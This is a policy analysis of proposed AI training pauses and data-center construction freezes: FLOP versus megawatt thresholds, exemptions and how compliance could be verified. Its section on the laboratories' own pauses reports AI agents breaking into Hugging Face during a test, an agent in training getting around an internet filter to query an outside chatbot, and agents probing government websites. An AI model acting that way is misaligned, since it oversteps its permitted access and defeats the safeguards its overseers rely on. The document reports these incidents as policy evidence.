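Other parts of the bill could still apply to a model in use, because they depend on what the model can do. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans, modifying their own functions and helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Researchers have already caught current models deceiving people in tests, so the ban's scope would depend largely on how much deception it takes to qualify. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, changed or shut down, according to Tom's Guide.

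The bill's definition of superintelligence matters for existing models too, and it seems to have narrowed as the bill developed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that could match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Some models on sale in 2026 arguably met that description. The introduced bill, as Stan describes it, covers only systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

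After the pause, developers would submit their plans to the department before building an advanced system. They would also need federal approval before deploying it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The 10^25 figure would then be the threshold for licensing rather than a cap.

Senator Hawley's 2025 bill, S. 2938, would make its testing threshold of 10^26 operations harder to change. According to CongressDocket, a bill-tracking site, a new definition would require a rule from the Secretary of Energy and approval from Congress. The yearly revisions in the Sanders and Casar bill would help the cap keep pace with better training methods, but they would also let a secretary who opposed the pause raise the cap.

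Neither bill could stop a training run in another country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make it American policy to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would take effect without one.

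### The laboratories' own pauses

Two leading AI companies stopped some of their own training in 2026, which gives some idea of whether training can stop while services continue. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

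On August 31, Anthropic described a pause of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and had spent several weeks without its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. On September 1, it released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1.

Both companies paused part of their training but kept selling AI, which was possible because training a new model and serving an old one are separate jobs. Their pauses are weaker evidence about the effects of a law that lasts for years, because each company chose what to pause and for how long, and customers had little time to notice that the models weren't improving. A company that could not train a better model for two years would have more trouble keeping its customers and investors, especially if foreign rivals kept training.

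On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

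OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear how far the pause extended to products customers were using. But the company evidently thought pausing training was not enough. A finished model that can browse the web and run programs can break into a computer without further training, and a training-compute cap would leave it running.

In all of these pauses, the companies stopped activities that looked risky, regardless of their FLOP count. Reinforcement learning was prominent among them. A cap that counted only pretraining would have allowed all of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped. The Sanders and Casar bill would probably have forbidden it, at least for their flagship models, because it would ban modifying any system above 10^25 FLOP.

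### A number instead of a capability

Critics object that caps limit training computation, when the danger comes from what a model can do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about an eighth as much training computation as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, yet by OpenAI's own figures it correctly answers about 80 percent of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Meta reported about 51 percent for its model. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have banned Meta's model and allowed OpenAI's stronger one. Part of the difference in scores is that gpt-oss-120B can reason at length before it answers, which uses computation that a training cap doesn't count.

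Supporters of caps reply that nobody can reliably test a model's capabilities before it exists. OpenAI did accurately predict how well GPT-4 would guess the next token, using small models that took at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But the company also said that some of GPT-4's abilities were hard to predict, and a law about dangerous AI would concern specific abilities, such as breaking into computers.

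A regulator could instead wait and test the finished model, as many AI rules do. This works well enough if the danger begins when the public gets access, but events in 2026 suggest that it can begin too early for a rule that applies only at release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the agent that got past the internet filter in September was still in training.

The Sanders and Casar bill shows why a legislator might want a compute threshold even alongside a ban on dangerous capabilities. Under the bill, individuals who recklessly violate certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. An engineer can calculate before a training run whether it will reach 10^25 FLOP, but not whether the model will deceive people. If the bill banned only dangerous capabilities, a cautious developer would have little idea which runs might break the law, and a careless one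 could claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

The lack of an advance test justifies using some stand-in for danger, but it doesn't show that 10^25 is the right number or that a model below it is safe. The bill's ban on precursor capabilities would cover some dangerous models under the limit, but the department usually couldn't confirm that a model had those capabilities until someone had trained it.

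## Drawing the line in megawatts or in FLOP

A construction freeze also needs a threshold, which its drafters must state in a unit that describes buildings, such as megawatts. A site's power limits how many FLOP its owner can perform in a given time, so drafters can convert one threshold into the other to see which is stricter.

### The 20 MW definition

S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill to freeze construction, counts a site as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether the site is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale". The second requires a rated capacity or peak load above 20 MW, plus either power supplies that can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or a cooling system that brings liquid to individual components or submerges the hardware.

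The equipment test is a rough way to tell AI hardware from ordinary computing. A rack of business servers usually draws less than 10 kilowatts, and fans can cool it. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so two in one rack can draw 20 kilowatts. An owner could get around the test by putting one such server in each rack, cooling it with air and wiring each rack for only 15 kilowatts. A 30 MW building laid out that way could hold about 21,000 H100s. This would not work with Nvidia's newer NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling.

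The "at scale" test would probably cover that building anyway, but the bill sets no threshold for it in chips, users or FLOP. Courts try to avoid readings that make a clause redundant, so "at scale" presumably includes some sites that the 20 MW test leaves out. A company with a 5 MW AI site could not be sure it was free to expand.

The clause covers sites that "are used" for AI, so the developer of an unbuilt 19 MW project could argue that the freeze would not apply until the site opened. The site would then become an existing AI data center, which the owner could not upgrade. A judge might instead look at how the developer intended to use the building.

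Sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected" count as one if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them. This stops a firm from building three 15 MW halls side by side and calling them separate sites. It is unclear whether a fiber-optic cable makes two sites "connected". If it does, nearly all of a cloud company's data centers would form a single site. But judges often interpret a catch-all phrase in light of the words before it, which here would limit "otherwise connected" to physical neighbors. Under that reading, a company could build two 19 MW sites in different counties, link them by cable and use both for one training run.

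### From megawatts to FLOP

Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 MW, or 1 kilowatt each. At that rate a 20 MW site runs 20,000 of them. If they average 40 percent of top speed, their output in a day is

20,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

One kilowatt per chip is a little low for a whole site because it leaves out most of the cooling. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which includes cooling and network gear, the site can power about 14,300 chips.

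A Blackwell chip in an NVL72 rack can do about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. The rack's 72 chips draw 120 kilowatts, or 144 kilowatts after adding a fifth for cooling and electrical losses. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, so 20 MW can power 10,000 chips.

| Chips in a 20 MW site | FLOP per day | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s at 1 kW | 6.9 × 10^23 | 35 hours | 14 days | 4.8 months |
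| 14,300 H100s at 1.4 kW | 4.9 × 10^23 | 2 days | 20 days | 6.7 months |
| 10,000 Blackwell chips at 2 kW | 8.6 × 10^23 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.8 months |

Training at 8-bit precision could cut these times by up to half, and chips that averaged 30 percent of top speed would take a third longer.

Senator Sanders's two bills set very different limits. His construction freeze would allow a site just under 20 MW, which could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about 40 days on H100s. His superintelligence bill would forbid a run half that size during its pause. To keep a 10^25 FLOP run from finishing within 100 days, a freeze would have to hold H100 sites below about 4 MW.

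State legislators have chosen widely different size thresholds. The Rockefeller Institute of Government compared moratorium bills from 14 states and found a threshold in ten of them. The table below adds the two state pauses already fully or partly in force, and assumes each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts.

| Threshold | Where | H100s at that size | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | Virginia bill | 700 | 13 months | 11 years |
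| 5 MW | South Carolina bill | 3,600 | 12 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 20 MW | S. 4214; Maine and New York bills | 14,300 | 20 days | 7 months |
| 25 MW | Pennsylvania bill | 17,900 | 16 days | 5 months |
| 50 MW | New York order; South Dakota bill | 35,700 | 8 days | 12 weeks |
| 75 MW | Texas grid pause | 53,600 | 5 days | 8 weeks |
| 100 MW | Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin bills | 71,400 | 4 days | 6 weeks |

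Only a few of these bills got far. Maine's legislature passed its 20 MW freeze and Vermont's passed a separate bill, HB 727, but the governors vetoed both bills, and attempts to override the vetoes failed, according to ION Analytics (2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that New York's bill was still on its way to Governor Hochul in early December.

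The states mostly wanted time to study electricity, water and pollution, so there is no reason to expect their thresholds to match any level of AI risk. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, also chose 25 MW for an executive order that sets stricter permit rules without pausing construction. Meyer (2026) writes in *What Shapiro's New Data Center Order Does* that the order covers "all but the smallest data centers". By that standard, a 100 MW threshold exempts many large ones, and a site just under it could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about four days.

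### What each threshold gets wrong

A megawatt threshold covers a lot of computing that poses no danger. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Most of those sites predate the AI construction boom, so they were probably doing ordinary work such as storing files and running company software. Cryptocurrency mines add to the total. The U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

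The equipment test in S. 4214 would exempt many ordinary cloud sites but still cover some harmless ones. Some bitcoin miners submerge their machines in liquid, so a 25 MW mine could legally be an "artificial intelligence data center" even though its chips cannot train a model. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that mainly simulates nuclear weapons, would also meet the definition because it draws about 30 MW and has liquid cooling.

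The same threshold leaves out small clusters that run for a long time. Training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, in 2022 used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of 20 MW, yet the training took roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP over about four months. A 19 MW site full of H100s could perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Unless "at scale" covered that site, its developer could build it during the freeze and then train a model with 17 times the computation that the superintelligence bill would allow.

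A FLOP threshold avoids both of these mistakes. It leaves cloud sites and bitcoin mines alone whatever their size, and it counts a slow training run as much as a fast one. But a developer can stop just below the limit and lose almost nothing. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a formula for how a language model's prediction errors shrink as training compute grows. Some error always remains because text is never fully predictable, but the rest falls roughly in proportion to C^-0.15, where C is the training compute. A developer who stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25 would have about 1.6 percent more of this avoidable error, which users would hardly notice.

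No sudden change in capability is known to happen at 10^25 FLOP or any other round number. A regulator who thought models become dangerous at 10^25 would therefore have to set the limit well below it. Even at a limit of 10^24, a model would have only about 43 percent more avoidable error than one trained at 10^25.

Drafters of a freeze could also measure sites by their computing speed. President Biden's revoked order required reports on computing clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and, as Ansari notes, had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition helps separate AI clusters, whose chips constantly exchange data, from rooms of servers that work independently. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second draws about 140 MW with H100s and 80 MW with Blackwell chips, so the threshold covers smaller buildings as chips improve, without revision.

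### A fixed threshold after three years

A fixed megawatt limit allows more computation each year because chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI has put the improvement at about 40 percent a year for leading AI chips, or a factor of 2.7 over three years. If that continues, a 20 MW site in 2029 will have as much computing capacity as a 55 MW site has now. A FLOP threshold doesn't weaken in this way, because 10^25 operations is the same amount of computation on any chip, although better chips let more people afford it.

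Better training methods weaken both kinds of threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, based on how much computation language models needed to predict text equally well. Other estimates of the yearly factor are around 6, and the highest are around 60. The high estimates tend to compare models' test scores, which also reflect better data and post-training. Part of the gain may come from small models that learned from larger models' answers, in which case some of the computation went into the larger models.

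The table shows how much training it would take three years from now to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. Today's run would last about nine and a half months on 1,000 H100s.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 11 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 32 hours |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 | 2 minutes |

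The last row is very hard to believe, and a rate of 60 times a year probably can't last three years. But even the first row is a problem for a fixed cap. To block models as capable as those trained with 10^25 FLOP today, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $500,000 at $2 per chip-hour. These rates come from years in which companies spent heavily on experiments, so progress might be slower during a pause.

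A megawatt threshold would have to fall faster than a FLOP threshold, because it would have to offset improvements in both training methods and chip efficiency. If methods improve 3 times a year and chips 1.4 times, the threshold would have to shrink by a factor of 4.2 annually. Twenty megawatts would become 4.8 after one year, 1.1 after two and 0.27 after three. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers exceed 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about that much power. Satellite images are unreliable for finding data centers below about 10 MW. A construction freeze can slow the growth of the largest sites for a few years, but nobody could keep lowering its threshold to match a fixed level of capability.

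Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years of average progress, so a regulator who reviewed the cap once a year might learn of the next such invention too late.

European regulators, by contrast, face pressure to raise their threshold. Ansari reports a recommendation to move the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. That makes sense for a law that gives extra duties to the few most advanced developers, since a fixed threshold would gradually cover many ordinary ones. A pause is meant to stop models from becoming more capable, so its threshold has to fall. Legislators who adopted the European threshold and its revision schedule for a pause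 would probably raise the threshold when they needed to lower it.

### Who could change the number

S. 4214 lets the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas and inspect sites, but it gives no agency the power to revise the 20 MW threshold or define "at scale". Congress would have to pass another law to change the threshold. The AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold, though Ansari notes that it contains no formula for doing so. The draft by Scher and colleagues puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and keeps the council small so that it can act quickly. The superintelligence bill is the most flexible of the domestic proposals because it provides for yearly revision by a cabinet secretary.

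Lowering a threshold would also change the legal status of existing models and construction projects. Suppose a developer legally trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the secretary then cut the limit to 3 × 10^24. Because the bill forbids modifying covered systems during the pause, nobody could fine-tune that model anymore. A lower megawatt threshold could halt a 10 MW site halfway through construction. Regulators would need to say whether each new threshold applied only to later projects, and developers would hurry to start projects before it took effect.

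Legislators could instead write into the law a schedule that divides the cap by three every year unless Congress votes otherwise. The estimates of progress vary so widely that no schedule would be accurate. But even a schedule based on the lowest common estimate would be better than a fixed number, and it would not depend on a secretary who might want the cap to rise.

### Sites half built and models half trained

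S. 4214 contains no exemptions. The hardest exemption to refuse would probably be one for data centers already under construction, where workers have jobs and owners have spent money. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed her state's freeze in April 2026, citing the jobs tied to a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to Reuters' *A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). She said she would have signed the freeze if it had exempted that project.

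Granting the same exemption nationally would exempt a lot of capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects American data centers to have 38 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Buildings for 22 of those gigawatts are already going up. If all 22 went to AI, they could power about 13 million Blackwell chips, compared with the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. The remaining 16 gigawatts mostly have financing, and site work has begun, so a broad definition of "under construction" could exempt nearly everything due in 2027.

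SemiAnalysis also concluded that existing local moratoriums and New York's order were together likely to delay only about 2.3 gigawatts, partly because they do not revoke approvals developers already have. That figure excludes the Texas permit pause.

Refusing the exemption would bring lawsuits. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that landowners near Lake Tahoe were not automatically entitled to compensation for a 32-month building moratorium. Owners affected by S. 4214 might have a better case, because the bill has no end date and would stop construction already under way.

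The cutoff date also affects whether developers can act early to avoid a freeze. New York's order took effect the day Hochul signed it (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026), so developers had no chance to rush their paperwork. The legislature's bill would exempt any project started by its effective date, which gives developers a reason to start building sooner.

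A training-compute cap would raise the same question about unfinished training runs, but an exemption would be easier to refuse. Developers regularly save a run's parameters and could resume it after the pause, whereas an empty building costs its owner money every month. An exemption would also be dangerous because a laboratory could start the largest run it could manage the day before the law took effect. With 100,000 H100s, the run would pass 10^26 FLOP within a month.

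### Hospitals, public services and repairs

New York's medical exemption covers only sites "primarily used for" care, according to Davis Polk (2026). It exempts few sites, since hardly any hospital needs a 50 MW data center. However, hospitals and public agencies rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and a cloud site with thousands of customers is not primarily used for medicine. Few legislators would want to vote against hospitals, but extending the exemption to any site that serves hospitals or emergency services would cover most of the country's large cloud data centers. A safer version might reserve part of the existing capacity for those services during a shortage.

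Hospitals rarely train large models from scratch, so under a training-compute cap, an exemption for modest fine-tuning would cover most of the training they do.

A freeze would also have to let owners make repairs. To keep repairs from becoming upgrades, regulators could allow any replacement that does not raise the site's total operations per second, so an owner would have to remove two old chips for each new one that was twice as fast. Expansions are harder to regulate with a size threshold. Under New York's bill, an existing large data center would have to fund benefits for its neighbors only after a "major expansion" of 20 MW or more, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. If a freeze used the same test, an owner could add 19 MW at a time unless the law counted all the additions together. S. 4214 avoids this problem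 by setting no minimum size for an upgrade.

### Science, defense and small firms

Much scientific AI would need no exemption from a cap of 10^25 FLOP. Two developers of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Epoch AI estimates that the program took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, below even the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. A construction freeze would cause scientists more trouble, because a supercomputer that simulates the climate can use as much power as one that trains chatbots.

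Exempting "research" in general would be a serious mistake, since training a new AI model is research. New York's order partly avoids this. According to Foley & Lardner, it exempts only "specified research", and Davis Polk's examples are quantum computing and biomedicine. Scher and colleagues would make exceptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. But writing software is also a specific application, and a very good programming model could help automate AI research, which their agreement is meant to prevent. A list of permitted uses would be safer than a general exception for narrow AI.

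Congress would find it very hard to refuse the military an exemption from S. 4214. El Capitan's successor would need one, as would any large computing center for intelligence work. A narrow exemption for government-owned machines that do not train general AI models would allow these at little risk. If the exemption also covered contractors, a leading AI company with a defense contract could keep building data centers or training larger models for the Pentagon. Even the narrow version would be difficult in an international agreement, because each government would suspect the other of using it to hide a training run. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments themselves promise not to develop superintelligence.

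Small firms would also ask for relief, which a megawatt threshold already partly provides. A compute cap affects them more directly because a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A similar exemption from a cap would let some of the most ambitious laboratories through, because a firm with few employees and no sales can still train a very large model. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever cofounded to build safe superintelligent AI, raised $2 billion in 2025 without having released a product.

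### Safety research

Researchers who study how to control AI need access to powerful models, and often need to retrain them to see what changes. A pause that prevented this would waste much of the time it was meant to provide. But the same work can make models more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train AI systems from people's judgments of which behavior was better. OpenAI later used that method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. An exemption that depended on a project's stated purpose would have allowed all of that work.

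A limit on the amount of retraining would be easier to apply. Fine-tuning the largest Llama 3.1 model on 100 million tokens, which is plenty for many safety repairs, takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The fine-tuning with 800,000 examples that made DeepSeek's smaller models better at mathematics would take about 10^22 FLOP on the same Llama model, assuming 5,000 tokens per example. An allowance of 10^21 FLOP per model would permit the repair and forbid the larger job. The allowance would have to cover all retraining of that model combined, or a developer could claim it every week. It would also have to fall over time, because better methods will achieve more with the same compute.

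## Checking compliance with a construction freeze

A construction freeze is fairly easy to check while a site is going up, because building a large data center leaves public evidence at nearly every stage. There is much less evidence once the building is finished. S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill, would also restrict upgrades to finished buildings, which would be harder to check.

### Permits, contractors and neighbors

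A developer's application for an air-quality permit often gives the site's address, its owner, the number of buildings and the capacity of each backup generator. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that these permits also often list gas turbine models and capacities that developers leave out of their press releases.

Grid operators report large new customers, and building contractors like to advertise their work. The construction firm Mortensen, for instance, has discussed its part in building Hyperion, the Louisiana data center that S. 4214 mentions in its findings. Baker and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that suppliers' records could also expose a hidden site, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips.

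Developers' announcements are less reliable than satellite images. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna said the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman were complete. Satellite images showed the steel only nearing completion that August, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Khazna had a reason to exaggerate its progress, but a developer would have a reason to understate it during a freeze.

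People who live near a data center can help check compliance. Officials had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. By April 2025, photographs from a flight commissioned to check the site showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra ones. In February 2026 the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, offered training in North Carolina on tracking data centers with satellite images.

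### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds and measures sites for its public catalog of AI data centers. A search usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. In one case, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings and matched them to an Amazon data center they already knew about in Indiana.

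A warehouse can be as big as a data center, so the researchers look outside the building for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Then they count and measure the fans. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model, which uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates that the towers can remove 210.5 MW of heat. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to about 212 MW.

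Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a data center's cooling capacity is a good guide to its power. Epoch AI subtracts a little for heat from power supplies and lighting to get the power of the computing equipment. It then multiplies by 1.2 for sites owned by the big cloud companies, or 1.4 for most other owners, to get the power of the whole site.

Most estimates are less exact than the one for Omaha. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A site estimated at 25 MW by this method could easily be an 18 MW site, which is below the 20 MW in S. 4214's definition. The researchers also once misidentified the type of cooling at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. Comparing several sources helps catch such errors.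 For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

The number of chips is harder to establish. If the owner doesn't disclose it, Epoch AI estimates it by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, assuming that the site holds the kinds of chips its owner was buying shortly before the site opened.

Heat can also show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50 MW data center in Vineland whose reported startup date was October 2025. The cooling units were on the roof but cold, so the company concluded that the building was not yet running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but the method is simple enough for a government to repeat.

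### Why 15 percent is not a detection rate

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI identified facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. This does not necessarily mean that researchers searched satellite images for the facilities housing the other 85 percent and missed them.

But the 15 percent figure dates from November 2025, when the catalog opened with 13 sites chosen from the largest in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their combined capacity at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. The 20.2 million figure is a separate Epoch AI total. It probably also measures computing capacity rather than the number of physical chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* states its totals in H100-equivalents.

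The share rose quickly when the researchers widened their search. It reached 46 percent by December 3, 2026, although Epoch AI considers anything from 30 to 79 percent plausible. The catalog now has 99 sites. In *Vulcan Holiday Update*, SynMax claims to monitor more than 95 percent of the capacity on one industry list. A secret project would not be on that list, so this figure isn't a detection rate either.

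In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested whether a program that classifies satellite images could recognize known data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The limit is around 10 MW because smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, assuming 1 kilowatt per H100.

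| Site | H100s | Cooling visible from above | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure rests on a single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A high recognition rate also doesn't show how many factories the program would wrongly flag in a search of the whole country. Some large sites are hard to measure from above. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

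These results suggest that satellites could check compliance with S. 4214 fairly well, because its 20 MW threshold is twice the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. They would be much less useful for a 1 MW freeze, such as the one in Virginia's bill. An inspector there would depend on permits and utility records, which may not be enough to tell a small AI site from a cold-storage warehouse with the same steady demand for power.

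Data centers of any size are harder to detect when someone is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. An American company would struggle to hide one at home, because hundreds of builders, suppliers and neighbors would have to keep quiet. A government hiding a site from a treaty partner could keep permits secret and close its airspace to other countries' aircraft, but it couldn't stop satellites from passing overhead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips rather than on finding secret data centers.

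### The Energy Department's powers

S. 4214 would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, require written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, none of which an outside researcher can do. Inspectors could count the racks directly. They could also compare the rooms with the floor plan, since Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might build hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

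The bill lets the Secretary decide whether to use any of these powers, so a secretary who opposed the freeze could ignore them. It also sets no fine or prison term for building during the freeze. The government could presumably ask a court to order the work to stop. Withholding later permits is a weaker threat, because the company could not legally build during the freeze anyway, and states and towns issue most of the permits a data center needs.

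The Secretary would have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center. Owners would have no duty to register, so the department would first have to work out which sites to include. Epoch AI's catalog would be a useful start, but it leaves out many sites below 100 MW.

The report would have to give each site's water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater and heat output, cooling chemicals and noise. It would also have to cover wages and benefits, the number of jobs, the site's financing, and its agreements over land, utilities and dealings with government, and include a certification that the site has used no public subsidies. None of the eleven items would reveal whether a company is training a model, or which one. The financing or utility agreements might identify a tenant, but they would not describe the tenant's work.

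The list is only a minimum, so the Secretary could add the number and type of chips. Asking about training runs would be harder to justify, because the bill's powers cover information "relating to the moratorium" and to the required reports, and a company could argue that a training run on existing chips is unrelated to construction.

Some of the environmental items could still help enforce the freeze. If a site's electricity use and heat output rose by half in one quarter, an inspector would have good reason to visit.

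### Old halls, converted buildings and private power

New chips in an existing data hall are the hardest change to detect. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, one entry in the catalog, estimates that the site has 237 MW of computing equipment and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. That is two thirds more power but four and a half times the computing capacity, mostly because the newer chips do more work per watt. An observer could probably see the cooling added for the extra power, but if Google replaced chips without adding power, the site could look the same from above.

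A converted building can also escape notice, at least at first. Colossus occupies a former appliance factory, and several bitcoin companies have turned mines into AI data centers. A mine already has a substation, uses a large, steady supply of power, and gives off a lot of heat. SatVu (2025) published a thermal satellite image of a large bitcoin site in Rockdale, Texas, that shows the cooling systems and electrical equipment. Such an image can show that the machines are running, but not whether they are mining bitcoin or training a model. Many conversions would still leave clues, because AI servers often need liquid cooling, and their owners usually want backup generators that miners don't need.

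Even an openly announced project may not look like a normal data center. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio combines ordinary data halls, space in other companies' buildings and weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. An inspector who checked only building permits for new halls could miss much of it.

Very large projects often plan to generate all their own power, and such a site may never appear in a grid operator's queue. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 still included fully off-grid power. But gas turbines are easy to photograph, and their air permit gives an inspector another record to check. The permit may be in a different state from the data center. For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI put its turbines across the border in Mississippi.

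Even with full access to a building, an inspector might not be able to tell whether new equipment is permitted maintenance or a violation of the freeze. Suppose an inspector finds 500 new servers in a hall that was running before the freeze, and the owner says they replaced broken ones. To check, the inspector would need a list of what was in the hall on the day the freeze began, with serial numbers, and S. 4214 doesn't require one. The department could build such a list early on by subpoenaing purchase orders. Even then, somebody would have to decide whether a faster replacement counts as an upgrade.

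### What a compliant site could still be doing

With permits, images and regular visits, the department could be confident that nobody had built a new data center well above 20 MW and that work had stopped at the sites it knew about. It could rule out upgrades with the same confidence only where it had a reliable inventory. The department could then estimate the most new capacity AI companies could have added, but it would learn very little about how they were using the capacity they already had.

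The department could use the quarterly electricity figures to rule out large training runs at only a few sites, those that were small or mostly idle. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s uses about 10 gigawatt-hours, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 40 percent of top speed. A 20 MW site running at 70 percent of its capacity uses about 30 gigawatt-hours in a quarter. At any other site, the same electricity could have gone to training or to answering users' questions.

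Knowing who owned the chips also wouldn't be enough to tell who was using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, and they often keep the arrangements for particular sites secret. Even for Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

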